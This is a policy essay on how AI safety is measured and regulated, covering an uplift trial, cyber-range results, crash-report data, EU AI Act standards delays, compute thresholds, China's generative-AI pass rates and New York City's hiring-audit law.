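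People who want stronger evidence before binding rules can reasonably cite this trial. It made the comparison Bommasani and colleagues had asked for and found no clear increase in risk compared with using the internet. A law that imposed expensive safeguards on every model with a high virology score would have covered models that gave beginners little or no measurable help. Knowing the answer to a question also doesn't give someone the manual skill to keep cells alive.

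People who want to regulate sooner can cite the same trial's uncertainty and age. Its estimate allows for more than a doubling, which is hardly reassuring when the harm could be a pandemic. The models dated from mid-2025, and developers had already released better ones when the results appeared in February 2026. By December 2026, the tested models were well over a year old. The trial also tested beginners, so it provides little evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist.

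The trial is good evidence against treating an exam score as a measure of uplift, but it shows little about how dangerous current models are. Repeating it with newer models and more people would help both sides. Researchers would need far more than 153 participants, or a task that more beginners can finish, to detect anything smaller than a very large effect. They would also have to publish quickly, because when a trial takes a summer to run and six months to report, the models it tested will always be old by the time the results appear.

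### How quickly models outgrow a test

Cyber tests have the opposite problem to the biology trial, in which hardly anyone succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. The designers had hardened this network and planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

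The models ran without their usual safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. A hospital with an alert security team might stop the same attack. Turning safeguards off is sensible in a test of capability, but the missing defenders and the extra access make the result a poor predictor of how often real attacks would succeed. The institute still considers the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to give both models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk.

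If a standards committee had adopted the small network in April, its test would have separated one model from all the others. By December, the leading models would probably all have passed it. The hardest network would not necessarily have been a safer choice, since it went from being too hard to distinguish OpenAI's models to being too easy in less than half a year. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June, never beat it, but GPT-6 Astra did so every time it completed a run.

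Only eight months passed between the first success on the small network and repeated success on the hardest one. These results come from one institute's tests of one skill, so they can't show how long tests generally stay useful, and progress could slow down. But other kinds of test also become outdated quickly. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were too close to distinguish them well. The saturation rate was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old. Many tests could therefore become uninformative while a committee is still drafting a standard based on them.

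How much this matters depends on how a law uses the test. If a law requires extra safeguards for any model that can beat a certain network, the test is still useful after every leading model has beaten it. All of them need the safeguards, and the test can still identify smaller models that catch up later. But it no longer helps a regulator decide which of two leading models is more dangerous, or whether a new one needs stricter safeguards than the last.

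Testers can keep an old network informative for longer by recording more than success or failure, such as the cost of an attack. If the cost of a successful attack fell from $168 to $5, many more criminals could afford to try it, even if the success rate stayed at 100%. The institute could also add active defenders, which would make the test harder and more realistic.

### Crash reports and the safety of self-driving cars

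If tests before release become outdated quickly and may not reflect real use, legislators might prefer to judge AI systems by what happens after release. Self-driving cars show that this is difficult. American authorities have collected data on them for years, but Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people often use these records to compare companies' safety, although the authorities did not design them for that.

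California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, occasions when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. A company may have few disengagements because its system is good, because it tests on easy roads, or because it tells its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make its cars more dangerous. The earlier reports left out tests on private roads, in simulations and in other states. California has since changed its reporting rules, so even one company's figures may not be comparable over time.

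A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes. Crashes are closer to what people mean by safety, but the federal data don't show how far each company's cars drove. Some reports contain unverified information, and several reports may describe the same crash. A company with good sensors and a remote monitoring team may also report more crashes because it learns of more.

An example with invented numbers shows how the ranking can change.

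| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 10 | 30 |
| Miles driven | 1 million | 10 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 10 | 3 |
| Human crashes per million miles on the same roads | 12 | 2 |

Accurate crash reports can support opposite conclusions about which company is safer. Company B has more crashes than Company A, but far fewer per mile. However, A drives in a crowded city and B on quiet suburban roads. Compared with human drivers in the same places, A has about 17% fewer crashes and B has 50% more.

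Better studies account for mileage and make a suitable comparison with human drivers. Kusano and colleagues, whose work Lin and colleagues discuss, compared 7.14 million miles of driverless trips by Waymo, a self-driving taxi company, with estimates for human drivers. A study of that size can reveal differences in common crashes but is far too small to compare death rates. If human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would have a 93% chance of driving 7.14 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers.

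Waymo's involvement made the study possible, because the company knew how far its cars had driven. But the company also had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues do not think this invalidates such a study, but they want researchers to be open about their data, definitions and assumptions, and they want independent teams to repeat the work where they can.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what must be true before anyone uses operational data to compare systems. It would specify the ability in question, the event to count, the opportunities for that event, the conditions of use, the data collection method and the basis for comparison. They do not offer a new safety score. A contract cannot supply missing mileage data, but it would show that the data were missing before anyone published a ranking.

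The same difficulty arises with the incident reports that AI laws increasingly require. If one company reports 50 unauthorised payments by its AI agents and another reports five, the first company's agents may be more dangerous, or the company may have ten times as many customers or be better at noticing mistakes. Regulators can still use the reports to investigate each failure and warn other companies. To compare the two companies, they would also need to know how many payments each company's agents handled, what kinds of accounts the agents could use and what share of mistakes each company was likely to detect.

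## Deadlines postponed because standards were missing

Some AI safety tests became outdated within months, but Europe's standards bodies took more than three years to finish one standard for the AI Act. The Act's duties for most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but shortly before that date the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into products such as lifts and toys, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

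### Three years of missed dates

CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, are responsible for the standards. They set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. The Commission sent them a first draft of its request in May 2022, and they returned it with amendments and questions. The Commission adopted the final version on 22 May 2023, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*.

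The request set a deadline of 30 April 2025. Two weeks before it, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC were behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026. Euronews (2025) then gave August 2025 as the target, so accounts of the delay start from different months, but the committee met neither date.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced emergency measures and a new target of the last quarter of 2026 in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). By January 2026, they did not expect to finish several standards until April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. The Commission had originally allowed 23 months for the work, and the finishing date had now slipped by two years.

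In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The duties would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other help were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. For AI in products, they would have begun twelve months after that confirmation, and by August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, dropped the link to standards and made the two latest dates the fixed start dates.

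The Commission's plan was appealing because firms would not have had to comply before they had instructions. But people from AI companies help write those instructions, and a company that disliked the duties would have gained from slow drafting, at least until the latest date the plan allowed. Fixed dates remove that incentive unless companies expect another postponement, but they can fall before the standards are ready, as the August 2026 date did.

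Sources disagree about when the EU adopted the change. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives June 2026, while the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives 8 July. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The official record, the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), shows that the Council adopted it on 29 June, which is the best date to use because that was the last vote. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, the date in its title. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

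### One subject finished, nine to go

The finished standard, EN 18286, covers how providers set up and maintain a quality management system, the written procedures a company follows to design, test and correct its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard supporting the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and firms have been able to rely on it for a presumption of conformity since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the EU had kept its original date, the duties would have begun ten weeks before even this standard took legal effect.

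The European Files reports that the 2023 request covered ten subjects. In October 2026, all except quality management were still pending. The sorting below is rough because most subjects involve both procedure and measurement.

| Subject | What a standard mainly has to settle |
|---|---|
| Quality management (finished) | Which procedures a provider needs |
| Risk management | How to find, judge and reduce risks |
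| Record keeping | What the system must log |
| Transparency | What the provider must tell users |
| Conformity assessment | How to check a provider's compliance |
| Data governance and quality | How to manage data, and how to measure its quality and bias |
| Human oversight | Which controls people need, and whether they catch errors |
| Accuracy | How to measure correct results |
| Robustness | How to measure performance under faults and unfamiliar conditions |
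| Cybersecurity | How to test resistance to attack |

The table gives little evidence that standards for procedures advance faster than standards that need a measured property. The finished standard is for one of the first five subjects in the table, which are all mainly procedural. If the order of completion were random, a procedural standard would still finish first half the time. The other four procedural subjects were unfinished in October, which is mild evidence against a faster pace for procedural standards.

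A better test would be the dates on which drafts reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. In October 2025 CEN-CENELEC said that the draft on quality management would reach this stage within weeks, and that a special group would finish six of the most delayed drafts. It did not name the six in that announcement. If most were about accuracy, robustness or bias, the case for the pattern would be much stronger.

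Quality management, the most procedural subject on the list, also had a head start because manufacturers have used standards on it for decades. But the drafters could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems. The European Commission found it unsuitable, partly because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk. International management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under the usual definition, a lender could manage its risk of losing money very well while its software turned away creditworthy applicants.

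Standards for measured properties face another obstacle when the Commission reviews the finished text. Its checklist includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices". A standard on harmful answers that let each provider choose the scorer seems unlikely to pass today, given how much the scorers in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study disagreed.

Drafters can avoid that problem by telling firms to choose a metric and justify it, which is roughly what the JRC expected for accuracy. Such a standard might arrive on time even if researchers had not agreed on a metric. Scientific disagreement can therefore make a standard vague instead of late, and counting missed deadlines will not reveal this.

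### Why the standards were late

The committee began work before the law was final. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, only nine months before the April 2025 deadline. The Commission originally requested general European standards that could later serve as a basis for harmonised ones, and it issued the amended request, which matched the final law, only in 2025. This timing explains the first missed deadline well, and it may explain the whole delay to the quality management standard, which appeared 23 months after the law entered into force, as long as the Commission had originally allowed. It can't explain why the other nine subjects took even longer.

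The procedure also takes time. A draft normally goes through a public enquiry, a formal vote of the national members and final ratification. The October 2025 measures let CEN and CENELEC skip the vote if the enquiry goes well, and leave any comments for the next version of the standard. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The two organisations clearly thought that procedure was part of the problem. But three months later the expected date for several standards had slipped again, by up to four months, so procedure was probably not the main cause of the delay. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the other causes, because disagreement about content is one reason committees vote late.

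Understaffing is a plausible but unmeasured cause of the delay. Smith, whose newsletter covers the standards work, lists the organisations' limited resources among the reasons, along with a tight timeline, complexity, the need for consensus, and requirements that existing international work did not cover. The special drafting group consisted of "already-active experts", which suggests that CEN and CENELEC could not easily find new ones. Volunteers and company employees do much of this kind of work, and without records of their hours, nobody can say how many months a larger staff would have saved.

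Covering fundamental rights required a different kind of work from earlier harmonised standards, which developed around the safety of physical products. An engineer can test, for example, how much weight a lift carries before its cable fails. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge" for standards.

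Suppose, for example, that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet the stated requirements. A hiring tool that makes no mistakes accepts 60 men and 40 women. To accept 50 of each, it would have to reject ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. A standard on bias must either specify which result is fair or leave that decision to the provider. Researchers could find out whether the requirements put women at a disadvantage, but they could not decide how much weight equal acceptance rates deserve. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to resolve such legal and political questions.

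Disagreement among researchers about how to measure safety is the hardest cause to find in the record. The Commission, CEN and CENELEC, and Smith don't name it directly in their explanations. The closest evidence comes from February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission says the main problems concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Unsettled science could easily cause problems with technical detail, but the other problems sound more like the ordinary difficulty of writing many connected documents at once.

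Scientific disagreement probably made some of the standards harder to write, but the public evidence does not show that it was the main reason they were late. The importance of each cause likely also varies by subject. The lack of a theory of safety might delay a standard on robustness, but would hardly delay one on record keeping.

### Why the duties moved as well

In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli objects to blaming only the standards bodies, because the duties could have applied without standards, whereas the law cannot work without national authorities to enforce it. Many member states had not appointed theirs, so Caroli considers their delays "an even more substantial factor".

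Hanane Taidi of TIC Council, which represents companies that check products for compliance, made a similar complaint in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Many governments had missed an August 2025 deadline to name authorities, and without them nobody could officially approve the companies that carry out the checks.

In the second recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), EU legislators blame a heavier burden than expected on late standards and the late creation of national governance and assessment systems. The two delays can make each other worse. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a provider of certain biometric systems may assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, but needs an outside assessor if no such standards exist. In August 2026, such a provider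 might have had no standard to follow and no assessor to use.

Caroli is right about the law, but most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems may assess themselves, so missing authorities would matter less to them. They mainly lacked instructions. The Commission could have supplied some by writing common specifications, the fallback described in Article 41. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that it was "concerned by the delay" but had no plans to write them and was considering guidance instead. It valued the consensus that standards bodies can reach. Officials writing the specifications would also have faced the same unsettled questions about bias and robustness, with fewer experts. Still, the EU had this option, so the missing standards did not force it to postpone.

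Politics partly explains that choice. European leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, five months before the first missed deadline. The Council of the EU's announcement of the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, presents the new law as part of that campaign and quotes the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna describing it as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The law also makes changes unrelated to late standards, such as exempting machinery from the Act's direct application and banning AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

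There is no sign that this pressure slowed the drafting, but it probably made postponement more attractive than the alternatives. Without the drafting delays, though, supporters of simplification would have lacked their most practical argument for moving the dates.

### Was the extra time worth it?

A firm that designed its own tests in August 2026 might have found a year later that a new standard prescribed different ones. It would then have had to defend its own tests or pay to start again. Either option would have been hardest for small firms. The EU postponed the duties partly to spare companies this, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Negotiators gave the same reason when they reached their deal in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The argument is strong as long as the standards arrive in time for firms to use them.

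The remaining standards may arrive only just in time. The quality management standard took three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If CEN and CENELEC finish the others in April 2027 and the Commission is equally quick, firms will have them in July, five months before the duties begin for stand-alone systems. The Commission's proposal would have given those firms six months.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay gives the EU more time but does not fix the Act's main problems, which lie in its design. The same standards have to serve healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one sector may be almost meaningless in another. Few assessors are qualified to check a product under several EU laws at once. A provider that lacked a standard in 2026 may still lack one at the new deadline,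 and the long uncertainty favours companies with enough money and lawyers to cope with it.

Raposo credits the EU with some improvements, including the ban on fake sexual images and a new EU-wide scheme in which small firms can test products under supervision. The prediction that standards will still be missing may be too pessimistic, since one has appeared and forecasts put others in 2027. The criticism of general-purpose standards is more serious because more time will not resolve it. A standard that covers both a medical scanner and an exam-marking tool can hardly set one error rate for both. Standards writers would have to produce a separate standard for each sector, which would take longer, or let each provider choose a rate, which would give providers less help.

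Civil society groups object for a different reason from Raposo, who thinks the Act asks too much of companies. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by several organisations, describes the changes as deregulation. Employers, schools and police forces already use AI, and the people affected must now wait longer for protections such as human oversight and risk management. AlgorithmWatch would have preferred guidance, more resources and timely work on standards. It also complains that the EU changed the law without a proper impact assessment.

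That last complaint matters because a good assessment would have compared the harm the duties might prevent over sixteen months with the money firms would waste on the wrong tests. Without these estimates, neither side can show whether the delay does more good than harm. The groups are probably right that some people will lose protection, but nobody knows how much protection firms would have provided in August 2026, with one unlisted standard and few authorities to check them.

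### Drafting behind closed doors

Outsiders cannot easily check why the standards were late, because the committee's agendas, minutes and working papers are not public. The committee's code of conduct also restricts what experts can reveal about who took part in a discussion and who those people work for. A record of the debates might show, for example, whether the robustness draft stalled because of the choice of metric or because nobody had time to write it.

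Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) claims that large technology companies dominate the standards work and that independent experts and civil society are outnumbered and short of money. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. In its reply, the European Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. It also admitted that it had no official statistics and that the committee's membership list did not show experts' professional affiliations.

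The questionnaire is weak evidence against the complaint, because an "independent" might be a consultant with clients in the industry, and a count of people does not show who has the time to write drafts. The EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation, which represents workers in the process, about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part. But the Commission reasonably argues that companies have technical knowledge that the drafters need. If the committee adopted the strict conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, AI providers could not take part.

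The Commission also argued that drafts have no legal effect until it lists the finished standard, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the court had not decided whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants.

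On 27 November 2026, fourteen months after opening the inquiry, Anjinho asked the Commission to make sure that the standards bodies work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The bodies could publish their minutes without banning company experts, and doing so need not slow the drafting much, since the minutes already exist. But experts might speak less freely if their employers could read what they had conceded.

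The Commission also tried to address the delay itself with an October 2026 plan to shorten standard-setting. Faster procedures would help most when a completed draft is waiting for approval. They would do little when drafters have no agreed way to measure bias, and might tempt them to leave the measure out. The warnings about the 2025 emergency measures apply here too, because objections are most useful before firms have built their products around a standard.

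### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's legislators postponed the state's AI Act because they wanted more time to negotiate amendments, not because they were waiting for a standard. The law, passed in May 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It was to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators failed to agree on amendments and moved the date to 30 June 2026. Businesses and Governor Jared Polis had raised concerns about the burden on companies.

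Colorado's law let companies base their risk management on existing documents, including ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission had found unsuitable. Legislators still postponed the law, so disputes over cost and scope can delay a deadline even when a standard exists. In Europe, too, a complete set of standards might not have ended the pressure for a delay.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect as scheduled on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year so that companies would have time to adapt. The largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

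A grace period lets officials see how companies interpret a duty before punishing anyone for getting it wrong. This could help where researchers disagree about tests, because companies would try several methods and officials could compare the results. The EU could have started the high-risk duties in August 2026 and suspended fines until the standards were ready, though national authorities would still have had to collect and compare what companies did. But a company that faces no fines may do very little until the grace period ends.

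## Laws that fixed a number early

Legislators do not have to wait for a technical standard if they write the measure into the rule itself. The EU, California, China and New York City all did this without agreement among researchers that their numbers measured safety. The EU and California decide whether a developer has extra duties by the amount of computation that goes into training its model. China set pass rates for chatbots and other generative AI, and New York City chose a formula for bias in hiring software.

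### Training compute

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", such as assessing that risk and reporting serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, these are models with "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes a model has once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, also used 10^26.

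A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for every combination of a parameter (a number that training adjusts) and a token (a word or part of a word in the training text). Two of the six come from processing the text, and four from working out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

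6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The model is well over the EU's threshold but reaches only about a third of California's. It would have crossed the EU's threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens, and would need about 42 trillion to cross California's.

The estimate needs care with designs that use only some of their parameters on each token. If the same model used 40 billion parameters per token, its training would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that it is unclear how to count operations for different types of systems.

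#### What the number misses

Critics argue that compute is a poor guide to danger, because better data and better designs can make a model more capable without more computation. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, an ability that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would take 2.5 × 10^24 in 2026. The EU's presumption would then cover the old model but not a new one that was just as dangerous.

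The thresholds also don't count inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. A model often does better if it reasons for longer or tries many answers and picks the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much computation per answer. In *Beyond Training* (2026), the example is a model trained with 10^24 operations that matches one trained with 10^26 by using extra inference. These are illustrations, not measurements, but in both, a model below the EU's threshold performs like models far above it.

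Extra inference costs money with every use. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the computation costs $100. That would deter a casual attacker, but a serious one might gladly pay the $168 it typically cost GPT-6.2 Astra to take over the UK institute's hardest test network. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests lowering the threshold for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference, as a partial fix.

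Developers can also stay under the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models or expanding an already trained model, according to work by Pistillo and Villalobos cited in *Beyond Training*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report, or whether they have disclosed every training run.

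#### The case for a cheap first filter

Casper and colleagues accept that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but argue that it may be the only workable one until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* likewise considers compute most useful as a first step in finding models that need closer examination. A compute threshold requires no scorer, question bank or agreement about what counts as a harmful answer, and a developer knows roughly whether a model will cross it before paying to train the model.

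This defence is much stronger for a law that only makes developers register models above the threshold than for one that bans those models. The EU's duties fall between the two, since assessing and reducing systemic risks takes substantial work.

The European Commission can also classify a dangerous model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. This could cover a small model that becomes powerful through inference, but someone would have to notice the model first. Regulators can therefore reasonably use compute to decide which developers to question, but it is a poor measure of whether a model is safe.

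#### Changing the threshold

The number of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has grown quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above it by April 2025, including two above 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25, with a range of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10^26. These counts do not translate directly into the number of models that the AI Act covers, but a threshold meant for a few exceptional models will apply to many more.

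The Commission can change the number itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The full clause, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as example reasons for changing the threshold, but contains no formula for adjusting it automatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly.

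In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 as the threshold in September. In California, only the legislature can change the number, but SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

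Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 in April 2025 would have cut the number of public models above it from about 30 to two. That would have spared many developers unnecessary work, but it would also have made dangerous models easier to miss, since efficient training and heavy inference let smaller models do more. No single number can fix both problems, because reducing unnecessary work requires a higher threshold, while catching dangerous smaller models requires a lower one.

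### China's pass rates for generative AI

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 states what share of a service's answers must be safe. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which providers have to file with the authorities. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out these tests:

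| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass level |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% safe |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
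| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test is sensible because a model could pass the others by refusing every question. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a model cannot just avoid politics.

The drafters based the standard on a technical document that the same committee published in February 2024, available in translation as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. That document already contained the main pass levels. CSET notes that the final standard gives much more detail than an earlier draft did about practices such as keeping personal information out of training data.

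#### What the standard counts as safe

An answer is safe if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. Nine concern discrimination. The rest include revealing trade secrets, defaming people, invading their privacy and giving grossly inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

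Many researchers outside China would agree that a chatbot should not defame people, but would call some of the political rules censorship. An accurate description of a protest might fail if testers thought it harmed the national image. The list does not name biological weapons or loss of human control, although "endangering national security" could cover the weapons. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, and the drafters' own English title uses "security", while CSET mostly uses "safety".

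#### What a 90% pass rate means

The samples are large enough to be informative. A service with a true pass rate of 90% would usually score between 88% and 92% on 1,000 questions. The international fraud exercise had far fewer tasks, so the same service would usually have scored between about 83% and 97% on it.

A more serious weakness is that every failure counts equally. The question bank for the answer test needs at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. Suppose a model answers every question on three of these risks unsafely, including promoting terrorism, and answers everything else safely. If the bank has only the minimum number of questions, with 50 on each of the three risks, the model fails 150 out of 2,000 and its expected score is 92.5%, which is a pass. The refusal test is stricter. Its bank can have as few as 20 questions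 out of 500 on each risk, so a model that never refused questions on two risks but refused all the others could have an expected score of 92%, which is a fail.

Providers that assess their own services can also influence the questions. The minimum numbers for all 31 risks add up to 1,130, which leaves 870 questions that could be easy. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then test it again. If the same questions appeared in the final assessment, a high score might show only that the model had learned them. Monthly updates to the question banks should help, as long as the new questions are hard.

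There is little public evidence on whether the standard has made Chinese services less harmful. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because competition is fierce and companies release new models quickly. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped to draft it, together with universities and state bodies, so large companies probably expected to meet its levels. The authorities could make the standard much easier to judge by publishing how many services fail and on which risks.

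### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city enacted the law in December 2021, and its detailed rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law.

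The rule, which AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) reproduces, tells auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. This is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share of the most selected group. The hiring tool that made no mistakes in the earlier example accepted 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is

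0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67.

Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could use a tool with a ratio of 0.67 after publishing that figure, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women. The impact ratio for interviews is then 0.25, but the audit doesn't have to report it.

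#### What researchers found

Wright and colleagues found only 13 different audit reports (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for longer and found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits from July 2023 to early November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report said that more than 98% of these companies used applicant-tracking software.

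An employer without an audit may still be complying with the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer needs an audit if a tool counts for 40% of a decision and two human ratings count for 30% each, but not if the tool counts for 40% and an interview for 60%. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and outsiders can rarely check. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

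The published results can look good or bad depending on whether one counts ratios or audits. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. An audit with 30 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, would have about a 70% chance of including at least one below that threshold.

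Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose the tool selects 50% of men and 40 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.8, and that the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to 1.2. If it rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. Using this worst-case assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could really be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

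Some audits could not have revealed bias. The rule allows test data when an employer has too little real data, and one auditor gave imaginary applicants random scores. More than half of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, as the formula requires.

#### Weak enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached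 the department.

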